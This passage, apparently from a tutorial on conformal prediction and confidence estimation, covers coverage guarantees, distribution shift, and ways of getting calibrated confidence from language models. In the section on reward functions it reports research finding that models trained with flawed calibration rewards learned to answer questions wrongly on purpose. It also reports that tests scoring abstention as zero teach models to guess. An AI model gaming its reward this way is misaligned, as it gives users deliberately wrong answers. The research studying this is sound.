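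Coverage can also differ with the size of the set. A set with all three answers always contains the right one. If 20% of applicants get such a set and overall coverage is 90%, then coverage among the other 80% is 70/80, or 87.5%. The bank therefore can't assume that sets with a single answer are right 90% of the time, and would have to measure coverage separately for each set size.

In *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, You, Ou and colleagues (2026) found even more uneven coverage among intensive-care patients. They used 106,488 records from 82 hospitals to predict deaths in hospital, with a coverage target of 90%. With one type of model, the prediction sets contained the true outcome for 89.5% of all patients but only 16.1% of those who died. Fewer than 11% of the patients died, so predicting "survives" for everyone would have been correct for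 at least 89% of them.

The coverage of deaths also depended heavily on the scale of the predicted probabilities. Multiplying every patient's predicted odds of death by four left the ranking of patients unchanged but raised the coverage of deaths to 59.3% after recalibration. Dividing the odds by four lowered it to 2.4%. Overall coverage stayed between 89.4% and 89.6%, so a hospital that checked only overall coverage would have missed these changes in the coverage of deaths.

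You and colleagues corrected this by calibrating separately for each outcome and level of predicted risk, which raised the coverage of deaths to 90.8%. However, the sets then contained both outcomes for 63.7% of patients. Those sets are always correct, but they give a doctor no prediction. If overall coverage stayed near 90%, the sets for the other 36.3% of patients would have been right about 72% of the time.

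### Why no method can promise 90% to everyone

*Marginal* coverage is an average over all cases. An applicant would prefer *conditional* coverage, which holds for people with exactly her features. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. These ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25.

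Vovk and, separately, Lei and Wasserman had already shown that no useful method can guarantee conditional coverage for every possible distribution of the data. If the features include continuous quantities, such as exact income, no calibration case matches the applicant exactly. Without further assumptions, the data cannot rule out that people exactly like her behave unlike everyone else. For numerical outcomes, any method with the guarantee must therefore produce intervals of infinite average length for almost every such applicant. One method that meets the requirement randomly returns the set of all numbers 90% of the time and an empty set the other 10%.

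The result doesn't apply to feature values that many people share. The two yes-or-no features in the earlier loan table give only four kinds of borrower, so a bank could calibrate each kind separately. The result also doesn't rule out good conditional coverage in practice. If similar people have similar outcomes, some methods approach conditional coverage as the data grows, but the marginal guarantee holds without that assumption.

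Barber and colleagues asked whether a method could meet a weaker guarantee, such as 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, however the group is defined. A simple way to do this is to aim for 99% coverage overall. Misses then affect at most 1% of people, so even if they all fall in one group with a tenth of the population, that group's miss rate is at most 10%. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better, so the intervals must be about as wide as 99% intervals. The bank would also need at least 99 calibration cases to get a finite threshold.

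### Weaker promises that work

If a developer lists the groups in advance and they don't overlap, she can run the procedure separately in each group and get a guarantee for each. This works well if every group has enough calibration cases. The 75 calibration loans in the bank's earlier 5% group are enough, but dividing them by age and region could leave fewer than the minimum of nine in each part.

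If the groups overlap, Barber and colleagues compute a threshold for each sufficiently large group that the person belongs to and use the highest. They prove that the resulting intervals can be close to the best of their kind when the family of groups is simple relative to the number of cases. When the family is very complex, this approach does no better than the 99% intervals. For example, a family that includes every group a single linear cut-off can separate is too complex when there are more than twice as many features as cases.

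Groups with sharp boundaries are not the only option. Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, describe most of the existing guarantees with one formula. Let $\alpha(x)$ be the miss rate for people with features $x$, and let $f(x) \ge 0$ be a weight. The weighted miss rate is

$$\bar\alpha(f) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\,\alpha(X)\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\bigr]} .$$

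If the weight $f$ is 1 inside a group and 0 outside it, $\bar\alpha(f)$ is the group's miss rate. If $f$ is large near one applicant and decreases with distance from her, $\bar\alpha(f)$ is the miss rate among people similar to her, with the most similar counting most. A weight can also represent a new population in which some kinds of people are more common. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès showed how to keep $\bar\alpha(f)$ at or below the target for every weight in a family built from a limited number of basic functions.

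Lee and Ren allow much larger families but control the miss rates collectively. Their main version limits the root mean square of the weighted miss rates. If this is at most 10% across many neighbourhoods, at most a quarter of them can have a miss rate of 20% or higher, and at most a ninth a rate of 30% or higher. The guarantee is exact for a finite sample, but an applicant still doesn't know whether her neighbourhood is one of the exceptions.

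Guaranteeing coverage for one set of groups may also do little for another. A study by You and colleagues compared Gibbs and colleagues' method with calibrating separately for patients with and without one chosen measurement on record. Across a broad set of groups defined by which measurements were missing, the largest gap between actual and target coverage was 5.5 percentage points with Gibbs and colleagues' method and 12.5 with separate calibration. For the two groups defined by the chosen measurement, separate calibration had the slightly smaller gap, at 3.1 points compared with 3.6.

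Min, Peng and Zou (2026), in *A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications*, separate the remaining conditional error into three parts: error from imperfect estimation of the score, error from the limited number of calibration cases, and a mismatch between the threshold the method uses and the right one for this kind of case. If a developer gives mansions and small flats the same margin, more data will not remove the mismatch. She has to change the score, as quantile regression does, or let the threshold vary by giving more weight to calibration houses that resemble the new one. But if she gives weight only to close matches, few calibration houses are left to set the threshold.

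### Finding where the misses fall

A developer can check coverage in groups she suspects, but coverage may also fail in groups she hasn't thought of. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) trains a second model to predict which sets will miss the true value. If conditional coverage is exactly 90% everywhere, no model can do better than predicting a 90% chance of coverage for every case. A model that achieves a lower Brier score than this constant prediction on held-out cases has therefore found a violation.

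In the example with 97% and 27% coverage, the constant prediction has an expected Brier score of 0.090. A model that identified the hard tenth perfectly would score 0.046. The difference, 0.044, is the average squared distance between each person's actual coverage and 90%. Braun and colleagues' measure can also use absolute distance, which averages 12.6 percentage points here.

This test can reveal a problem but cannot rule one out, because a weak second model may miss the hard cases and underestimate the violation. Older checks overestimate violations in small samples. One of them searches many slices of the data for the worst coverage, and Braun and colleagues warn that with too few test cases, some slice will look bad by chance.

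*Conformal Prediction Assessment* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also trains a model to predict coverage but separates shortfalls from excesses. In the same example, half of the 12.6 points come from the hard tenth, whose sets are too small, and half from everyone else, whose sets are larger than necessary. The distinction matters because a set that is too small can leave out a default or a disease, while one that is too large is mostly just less informative.

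### The luck of one calibration set

The guarantee also averages over calibration sets. A developer normally calibrates once and uses the same threshold for thousands of cases. If her 19 loans happen to be easy to predict, the threshold will be too low for every future applicant.

When there are no ties, the coverage that results from one calibration set follows a Beta distribution, a family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1:

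$$\text{coverage} \sim \text{Beta}(n+1-l,\; l), \qquad l = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor .$$

The brackets here mean rounding down. The table shows what the formula gives for a 90% target.

| Calibration cases | Average coverage | Standard deviation | Chance of coverage below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9% | 8.3 points | 19.7% |
| 19 | 90.0% | 6.5 points | 19.8% |
| 50 | 90.2% | 4.1 points | 11.2% |
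| 200 | 90.0% | 2.1 points | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 90.0% | 0.9 points | Almost 0 |

In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) saw this in practice with a model that sorts images of colon tissue into nine types. They calibrated it many times on different small samples and measured the coverage each time. With 10 calibration images, 19% of the calibrations gave coverage below 85%, close to the 19.7% predicted by the formula. With 200 images, the shortfall disappeared.

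Conformal prediction guarantees coverage with a calibration set of any size, but only on average over repeated calibrations. A hospital that calibrates once may get coverage above or below its target. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration cases, which usually give coverage between 88% and 92% when the target is 90%. A hospital may never have that many cases of a rare disease, but it can still use the Beta distribution to report how far its real coverage might be from 90%.

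Calibrating each group separately makes the problem worse, because each calibration uses a smaller sample. For the bank's group of 75 borrowers, the standard deviation of coverage is 3.3 percentage points.

### When new cases differ from old ones

The proof fails if the new case is not exchangeable with the calibration cases. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) reports an extreme example for chronic kidney disease (CKD). Eniolade trained five classifiers on 279 patients from a hospital in Vellore, India, calibrated the prediction sets on 60 more, and tested them on another 61. With a target of 90%, coverage ranged from 80% to 98% on these test patients but fell to between 21% and 25% on 97 patients from a Boston hospital.

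These results are weak evidence of how conformal prediction would perform in an ordinary clinic. The Boston records come from a small demonstration dataset for workshops and software development. It lacked seven of the 24 features, so Eniolade filled them in for every Boston patient with the same typical values from the Indian data. About 63% of the Indian patients had the disease, compared with 24% in Boston. The classifiers ranked the Boston patients little or no better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.58, so no choice of threshold could have made the sets both reliable and informative. Eniolade presents the comparison as a stress test, not an estimate of clinical performance.

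The logistic regression model gave each Boston patient a single answer and covered 23.7% of them, exactly the share who had the disease. This suggests that it went wrong by predicting the disease for everyone.

The same model also had the lowest coverage in India, at 80%. Eniolade attributes this to the model's poorly calibrated probabilities, but the coverage guarantee doesn't require well-calibrated probabilities. With 60 calibration patients and 61 test patients, measured coverage has a standard deviation of about five percentage points, so chance alone may explain the result.

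The intensive-care study gives stronger evidence about using prediction sets calibrated at some hospitals for patients at others. You et al. repeatedly divided the 82 hospitals so that none supplied both calibration and test patients, and overall coverage was still 89.5% with the model described above. Differences between hospitals therefore don't necessarily reduce average coverage much.

Average coverage across hospitals can be accurate even when coverage at each hospital is not. If one hospital has 95% coverage and another of the same size has 85%, the two together have 90%. You and colleagues calibrated logistic regression separately by whether a measurement was recorded. When they pooled the test hospitals, this reduced the larger of the two groups' coverage gaps from 4.0 to 2.1 percentage points. When they evaluated each hospital separately, the average improvement was only 0.45 points.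 Much of the pooled improvement came from errors in opposite directions cancelling out across hospitals, which doesn't help a patient who attends only one of them.

*Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift* (2026) tested models that predict deaths from sepsis using gene activity. Each model was tested on four groups of patients left out of training and calibration. A logistic regression based on the activity of whole biological pathways averaged 91% coverage, against a target of 90%. Models based on individual genes fell well short of the target, although some were competitive at ranking patients by risk. Recalibrating with labelled patients from the new group brought coverage close to 90% for all of them.

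### Correcting for the difference

Recalibration on local cases is the most direct remedy, but it needs labels that a new hospital or a bank in a new market may not have. Tibshirani and colleagues proposed a method in 2019 that needs only the new cases' features. It gives each calibration case a weight $w_i$, equal to how common its features are in the new population divided by how common they were in the old one. The threshold becomes the smallest score $t$ for which

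$$\sum_{i:\,s_i \le t} w_i \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i + w_{\text{new}}\Bigr),$$

where $w_{\text{new}}$ is the weight of the new case.

Suppose 20% of the bank's old applicants were self-employed, compared with 40% in a new market. Each self-employed borrower in the calibration set gets a weight of 0.40/0.20 = 2, and each salaried one gets 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. Four of the 19 calibration loans went to self-employed borrowers, with scores of 0.31, 0.63, 0.72 and 0.91. For a new salaried applicant, the weights, including the applicant's own, add up to 15 × 0.75 + 4 × 2 + 0.75 = 20. The threshold is the lowest score at which the weights of all calibration loans up to that score reach 18, or 90% of the total. The loans with scores up to 0.72 have a combined weight of only 17.25, so the threshold rises to 0.91. The bank now keeps every answer with a probability of at least 9%, and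 a salaried Applicant D gets all three answers instead of two.

This restores the guarantee if the weights are right and if people with the same features have the same chance of each outcome in both markets. If a recession makes self-employed borrowers more likely to default, the weights cannot correct for it. With many features, the weights are also hard to estimate, and a few heavily weighted cases can determine the threshold. Weighting also could not have recovered the seven measurements missing from the Boston records.

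*Adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, instead adjusts the target as outcomes arrive. When a set misses the true outcome, the method makes the next sets larger, and after a success it makes them slightly smaller. With a 90% target, the adjustment after a miss is nine times as large as after a success, so the two balance when one set in ten misses. This keeps long-run coverage near 90% even if the population keeps changing, although coverage can still be poor for particular groups or over short periods. The method suits a weather forecaster, who learns the outcome the next day, but a lender that counts defaults over two years would adjust too late.

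Outcomes that arrive late can still show that a guarantee no longer holds. If the true coverage is 90%, the chance that fewer than 80 of 100 independent cases are covered is less than 1 in 1,000. A bank that sees such a result should stop relying on the old threshold and recalibrate, but it will already have made the loans.

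## Getting a confidence from a language model's answer

The bank's classifier gives each of its three answers a probability, and conformal prediction starts from those probabilities. A language model has no such list of answers. It gives probabilities to tokens, the words or parts of words it adds one at a time, and these give the probability of a particular wording.

A model asked which day a museum closes might write "Monday" with a probability of 50%, "It closes on Mondays" with 30% and "Tuesday" with 20%. The first two answers make the same claim, so the model answers Monday 80% of the time, although no single wording has a probability above 50%. The difference between the probability of a claim and that of any one wording grows with longer answers, because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply. A sentence of twenty tokens, each with a probability of 90%, has a probability of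 about 12%, even if it is true.

The 80% measures how often the model answers that the museum closes on Mondays, not the probability that it does. If the museum changed its closing day last year, a model trained on older text may name the old day almost every time.

### Where the number can come from

Developers have six main sources of confidence. The cheapest ones often require access that companies don't give to outside users.

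| Source | What the developer needs | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The probabilities of the output tokens | Almost none |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | The probability of the token "true" | One short extra request |
| A stated percentage | Only the text | A few extra tokens |
| Agreement between samples | Only the text | Several more answers |
| Semantic entropy | Only the text, and a program that compares meanings | Several more answers and the comparisons |
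| A probe on internal activations | The model's internal values and labelled answers | Training once, then almost none |

Token probabilities work best when an answer has only one natural wording, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. For longer answers, developers usually average the token probabilities instead of multiplying them. This removes the penalty for length, but the result still depends on how the answer is worded.

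Asking the model to judge its own answer largely avoids the wording problem. The developer shows the model the question and the proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and uses the probability of "true" as the confidence. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that models can express calibrated confidence when suitably prompted. But a model that has learned the wrong closing day may also accept that day when asked to check it.

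The easiest way to get a confidence from a language model is to ask in the prompt for a number from 0 to 100 along with the answer. The model generates this number as text, just as it generates the answer, so the number can depend on how the prompt is worded. It matches how often such answers are correct only if something in training made it do so.

A *probe* is a small model that uses a language model's activations to predict whether its answer is correct. Activations are the numbers the language model computes internally while producing the answer. If $\phi(x,y)$ is the list of activations for question $x$ and answer $y$, a linear probe learns a list $\theta$ with one weight for each activation and gives the confidence $\sigma(\theta^\top \phi(x,y))$, where $\sigma$ is the same function as in temperature scaling. Training the probe requires answers already marked right or wrong.

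Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) compared several of these sources on the same answers in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph, and often removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs. The trained model answered 63% of the questions correctly. The table also includes a second language model that they trained only to judge the first model's answers, and gives averages for six other sets of questions.

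| Source of confidence | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, other sets | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Linear probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Second language model | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |

The stated percentages did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Token probabilities were almost as badly calibrated, because the model usually reaches an answer while reasoning and then assigns it a probability near 1 when writing it down. But they ranked the HotpotQA answers better than the other methods did, so a correction fitted on a calibration set could make them useful there. The probe has a low ECE but ranks answers poorly. Its Brier score of 0.24 is no better than the 0.23 that comes from stating 63% for every answer.

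### Agreement and semantic entropy

Sampling estimates confidence from the consistency of the model's answers instead of from its stated confidence. A program sends the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and checks whether the answers agree. If seven of ten answers are Monday, the agreement is 70%.

Counting agreement is simple for dates and numbers, but comparing free-text answers requires recognising when two sentences mean the same thing. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring uncertainty over meanings instead of exact wording. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes the method as sampling several answers, grouping those with equivalent meanings and computing the entropy of the groups. A language-inference program does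 the grouping by judging whether one sentence follows from another.

If group $k$ contains a share $c_k$ of the answers, the *semantic entropy* is

$$H = -\sum_k c_k \ln c_k .$$

Ten answers might fall into groups of seven, two and one. Then

$$H = -(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 \approx 0.80 .$$

The entropy is measured in nats, the equivalent of bits for natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats. Ten different wordings of "Monday" would give the same value if the program compared strings, but zero if it grouped them by meaning.

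The method targets *confabulations*, errors that are arbitrary and so tend to change from one sample to the next. For example, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong birthdays for Adam Tauman Kalai. Each answer forms its own group, so the semantic entropy is $\ln 3$, or 1.10 nats, the maximum for three samples. On several question-answering tasks, semantic entropy detected errors better than token-level measures did.

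The entropy cannot detect an error that the model repeats consistently. If all ten answers give the museum's old closing day, they form one group and the entropy is $-1 \times \ln 1 = 0$, the same as for ten correct answers. The entropy can also be low when the wrong answers differ. DeepSeek-V3 counted the Ds in DEEPSEEK ten times and always answered 2 or 3, both of which are wrong. Two groups have an entropy of at most $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, so these answers look more reliable than the split of seven, two and one, where the seven might well be right.

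Entropy isn't a probability either, so to turn 0.80 nats into a confidence, a developer has to measure how often answers with about that entropy are correct on her own calibration set. Sampling ten answers also takes about ten times as much computation as sampling one, and the program may have to compare up to 45 pairs of answers.

### Why tests teach models to guess

Training affects all six sources. Pretraining pushes a model's token probabilities towards the frequencies in its training text, and base models' probabilities are often well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. GPT-4's probabilities were well calibrated before reinforcement learning but less so afterwards, according to OpenAI's results, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many questions, and training makes the answers that earn high rewards more likely.

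The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". An answer with probability $p$ of being correct then gets an average reward of $p$, so even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday is better than abstaining. Most published tests are scored the same way. Kalai and colleagues examined ten well-known benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

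Their remedy is to announce a confidence threshold $t$ with each question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for an error. A correct answer still earns 1 and abstaining earns 0. The expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p > t$. At $t = 0.75$, an error costs 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.80 − 0.20 × 3 = 0.20 on average by answering. With a 70% chance it loses 0.70 − 0.30 × 3 = −0.20, so it should abstain.

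Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the 4,326 factual questions of SimpleQA. They also tried a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary marking, this method reduced errors but lowered accuracy, so a developer who cared about the leaderboard would reject it. When the instructions stated the marking scheme, the method improved every model's score at every penalty. With no penalty, abstaining gains nothing, so the model instead chose the better of its two answers.

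Without the double check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that abstained on every question would have beaten them. The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough.

### Rewarding an honest percentage

A developer who trains her own model can put confidence into the reward. Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons, answers and states a confidence $q$. If $a$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

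$$R = a - (q - a)^2 .$$

This is the usual reward minus the squared error in the confidence. For an answer with probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is

$$p - \bigl[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\bigr] = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2 .$$

The last term is zero when $q = p$, so the model earns the most on average, $p^2$, by stating the true probability. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model should also choose the answer most likely to be correct. A model that is right 60% of the time earns 0.36 on average if it states 60%, and 0.27 if it states 90%.

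Other proper scoring rules can remove the second incentive. With the logarithmic score, the reward is $1 + \ln q$ for a correct answer and $\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. If an answer has an even chance of being correct, honestly stating 50% confidence gives an average reward of 0.5 + ln 0.5 = −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence near 0% gives a reward of almost 0, so the model gets a higher reward by answering wrongly.

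Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards have this flaw. Multiplying RLCR's squared error by a weight $k$ changes the expected reward for an honest answer to $p - kp(1-p)$. This reward rises with $p$ across its whole range only if $k \le 1$. At $k = 2$, an honest answer with a 25% chance of being right earns −0.125, again less than a deliberate error. Tan and colleagues report that on practical datasets, models trained with flawed rewards learned to answer some questions wrongly on purpose, while those trained with sound rewards were resistant to this.

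They also connect RLCR to Kalai and colleagues' penalties. Suppose there are many quizzes with different thresholds, and a model with stated confidence $q$ enters only those with threshold $t < q$. Any weighted average of the scores gives the model no reason to misstate its confidence. If the weight on threshold $t$ is $2(1-t)$, a correct answer earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$, which is RLCR's reward. Equal weights put more emphasis on high thresholds and penalize confident errors much more severely. A wrong answer at 99% confidence then loses about 3.6 points instead of 0.98. Tan and colleagues found that rewards of this kind tend to make models more underconfident than other sound rewards. A developer could prefer that where overconfidence is the more dangerous mistake.

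In Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA experiment, RLCR reduced the ECE of the stated percentage from 0.37 to 0.03, and accuracy was 62.1% compared with 63.0% for ordinary training. On the six other datasets, ECE was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.40 for the base model. AUROC was 0.68, higher than for any source in the earlier table. The percentages had therefore become informative, but an average error of 21 points on unfamiliar questions is still too large to take them literally.

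A later comparison, *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026), confirms the improvement but finds a larger drawback for some models. Lee and Lee trained models on mathematics and also tested them on six sets of reasoning and factual questions. For Qwen3-8B, the ECE of stated percentages on these questions was 0.48 after ordinary training and 0.22 after RLCR. A separate estimator trained on the model's answers reached 0.24, so it may give most of the benefit to a developer who cannot retrain the model. Token probabilities had an ECE of 0.45, and their AUROC of 0.50 was no better than guessing.

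For a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, however, RLCR reached only 52.1% accuracy on mathematics, compared with 59.5% after ordinary training. RLCR's proof describes the behaviour that would earn the highest reward, but training may not produce that behaviour. Lee and Lee's own method has the model give a second confidence, in the reasoning itself. When the answer is correct, the method penalises a gap between the two confidences. When the answer is wrong, it penalises high confidence in the reasoning. This method reached 56.7% accuracy with the Llama model, and for Qwen3-8B it lowered the ECE on the other questions to 0.17. All of these experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

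### How reliable current models' percentages are

Most users of commercial models can get a confidence only by asking for a percentage. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 15 models and 200 private four-option questions, asking each model every question three times. The questions were divided equally among physical scenes (such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it), precise arithmetic, the exact words of well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there (such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day). In the prompt, 100 meant certainty and 25 meant a random guess.

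The Brier scores ran from 0.103 to 0.367. Random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% would score 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, and five models did worse. But this baseline is hard for a model of middling accuracy to beat, because a model that is right 67% of the time would score 0.22 by always stating 67%. The last column of the table gives a fairer comparison, with the score from always stating one's own accuracy, for the two best models, the human tester and the five models that did worse than guessing.

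| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score from always stating its own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
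| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

By this standard, Claude Opus 4.1's percentages were somewhat informative, Gemini 2.5 Pro's were no better than a constant, and Claude Sonnet 4's and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's were worse. Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tied for the best Brier score because Gemini 2.5 Pro was more accurate, while Opus 4.1's percentages improved more on the constant.

GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at its low reasoning setting to 0.117 at the standard one, but was slightly worse, at 0.121, at the high one. The human result comes from a single volunteer who had one minute per question and access to the internet, so it gives little idea of how people in general would do. The four kinds of question also differ greatly in difficulty, so a model can improve its score by recognising the kind. Real questions may offer fewer such clues.

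In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested newer models in September 2026 on work closer to a financial analyst's. Each model answered 41 questions three times each by searching a folder of invented company documents, and stated its confidence in each answer. When the folder held only relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 answers a confidence of at least 90%. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% of the answers were right. When irrelevant documents were added, it gave 118 answers a confidence of at least 90%. Its confidence in those answers averaged 98.4%, and 81.4% of them were right.

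Anthropic's Fable 5 was much better calibrated. With only the relevant documents, its answers at 90% confidence or above averaged 94.5% confidence and were right 94.8% of the time. With the irrelevant documents added, average confidence in this range was 93.5% and accuracy was 88.9%. The model was overconfident in the 80–89% range, where only 13 of 20 answers were right with the relevant documents alone.

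The true gap for GPT-5.6 Sol may be smaller, because the automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". Accepting such answers changed 46 verdicts from wrong to right across the six models and two conditions. If these were spread evenly, each model would gain about four correct answers per condition, raising GPT-5.6 Sol's 82.9% to about 86%. It would still be overconfident by more than 12 points. A sole author at a private company ran the test. It used three attempts at each of 41 questions, which is much less informative than 123 different questions.

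Calibration error also depends on how hard the questions are. A model that gives 98% confidence for every answer is off by 16 points when it gets 82% right, and by 88 points when it gets 10% right. Calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level academic questions, is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust a model on routine questions. Calibration on easier questions can also be a poor guide to harder ones, as with ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, which was far more overconfident about the 87 open conjectures.

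### Choosing and validating a method

A developer who can see only the model's text can start by asking it for a percentage confidence, which adds almost nothing to the cost. For short factual questions, she can also draw a second sample and flag disagreements, then move to ten samples and semantic entropy if spotting errors more accurately is worth the extra cost. If she can see token probabilities, they are best tried first on multiple-choice and one-word answers. If she runs the model herself and has thousands of answers marked right or wrong, she can train a probe or a separate estimator. RLCR makes sense only if she is already using reinforcement learning.

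She can't learn from the published figures which method works on her questions, so she needs to run her own test. She might take 400 real questions from her users, run them through the exact model, prompt and search tools she plans to use, and have people mark the answers. They need to mark carefully, because rejecting correct answers makes a model look overconfident. When she divides the data in half, all versions of the same question belong in the same half.

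On the first 200 questions, she computes each candidate method's AUROC and drops the methods near 0.5, because rescaling their confidences wouldn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. She fits Platt scaling or another simple correction to the rest. She then compares their Brier scores on the other 200 questions with the score from always stating the model's average accuracy on those questions. A method that doesn't beat this constant gives her no useful information about individual answers.

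The threshold then depends on how much harm an error does. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is $t = 0.75$. Of the 200 test answers, 140 have a corrected confidence above 75%, and 126 of these are right. Giving only those answers scores 126 − 14 × 3 = 84, while giving all 200, with 156 right and 44 wrong, scores 156 − 44 × 3 = 24. She can compare every candidate method by this score, after subtracting the cost of any extra samples.

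The 126 out of 140 is an estimate, with a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, and it applies only to the mix of questions she tested. She should mark a fresh sample whenever she changes the model or the prompt, and separately check any topic where errors would be especially harmful. She should also spot-check answers that the model repeats consistently against an outside source, because sampling the model again will not reveal errors in them.

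## Error guarantees for free-text answers

Conformal prediction provides an error guarantee, which a confidence score does not, but its usual procedure checks every possible answer. Free text has no finite list of answers to check, and many wordings can be right. Long answers are also difficult because they can be partly right, as in a biography with nineteen correct facts and one wrong date.

To limit errors, a system can offer several answers, delete doubtful claims from a single answer, or decline to answer. A 90% guarantee means something different in each case.

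### Sampling until one answer is probably acceptable

*Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) replaces the list of all possible answers with a growing set of samples. The program draws answers from the model one at a time, adding each to the set unless its estimated quality is too low or it is too similar to an answer already there. It stops when a confidence score for the whole set is high enough, or after drawing 20 samples.

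If every sample had an independent 30% chance of being acceptable, seven samples would include an acceptable one 92% of the time. But the chance is unknown and differs between questions, so the developer has to calibrate the cutoffs for quality, similarity and stopping. She runs the program on calibration questions and counts how often the final set contains no acceptable answer. Suppose she has 100 questions and tolerates a failure rate of 20%. If the true rate were above 20%, she would see 13 or fewer failures less than 5% of the time, so she can accept cutoffs that produce at most 13 failures. If she tries many combinations of cutoffs, she needs a stricter limit, because one of them could pass by luck.

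The guarantee has two levels:

$$\mathbb{P}\Bigl(\mathbb{P}\bigl(\text{the set contains an acceptable answer} \mid \text{calibration data}\bigr) \ge 1-\varepsilon\Bigr) \ge 1-\delta .$$

In the example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.20 and $\delta$ is 0.05. The developer can be 95% sure that her calibration questions gave her cutoffs that work for at least 80% of new questions. Ordinary split conformal prediction guarantees the 80% rate only on average over many calibration sets.

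Quach and colleagues tested the method on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and TriviaQA, and the average failure rate never exceeded the target. On TriviaQA, averaged over the targets, the sets were less than half as large when the method used the model's token probabilities to decide when to stop sampling as when it drew a fixed number of samples.

The guarantee doesn't identify which answer is acceptable. A radiologist can compare five draft reports with the X-ray, but a person who asks for a birthday and gets five dates still has to look up the correct one.

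### Deleting claims until the rest is probably true

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a method that returns a single, less specific answer. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is true wherever in the state he was born, so a vague statement works like a prediction set containing many precise ones. The method uses GPT-4 to split an answer into separate claims. It then scores each claim, deletes those with low scores and joins the rest into a shorter text. In their tests, the best practical scoring method was to generate five more answers and count how many repeated the claim.

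Suppose an answer has five claims with scores of .95, .90, .70, .40 and .20, and the calibrated threshold is .60. The program keeps the first three claims and deletes the other two. If the developer calibrated the threshold for an 80% target, at least 80% of shortened answers, on average, contain no false claims. This guarantee holds even if the scores are not accurate probabilities. If they were accurate and the claims were independent, all three remaining claims would be true only about 60% of the time (.95 × .90 × .70).

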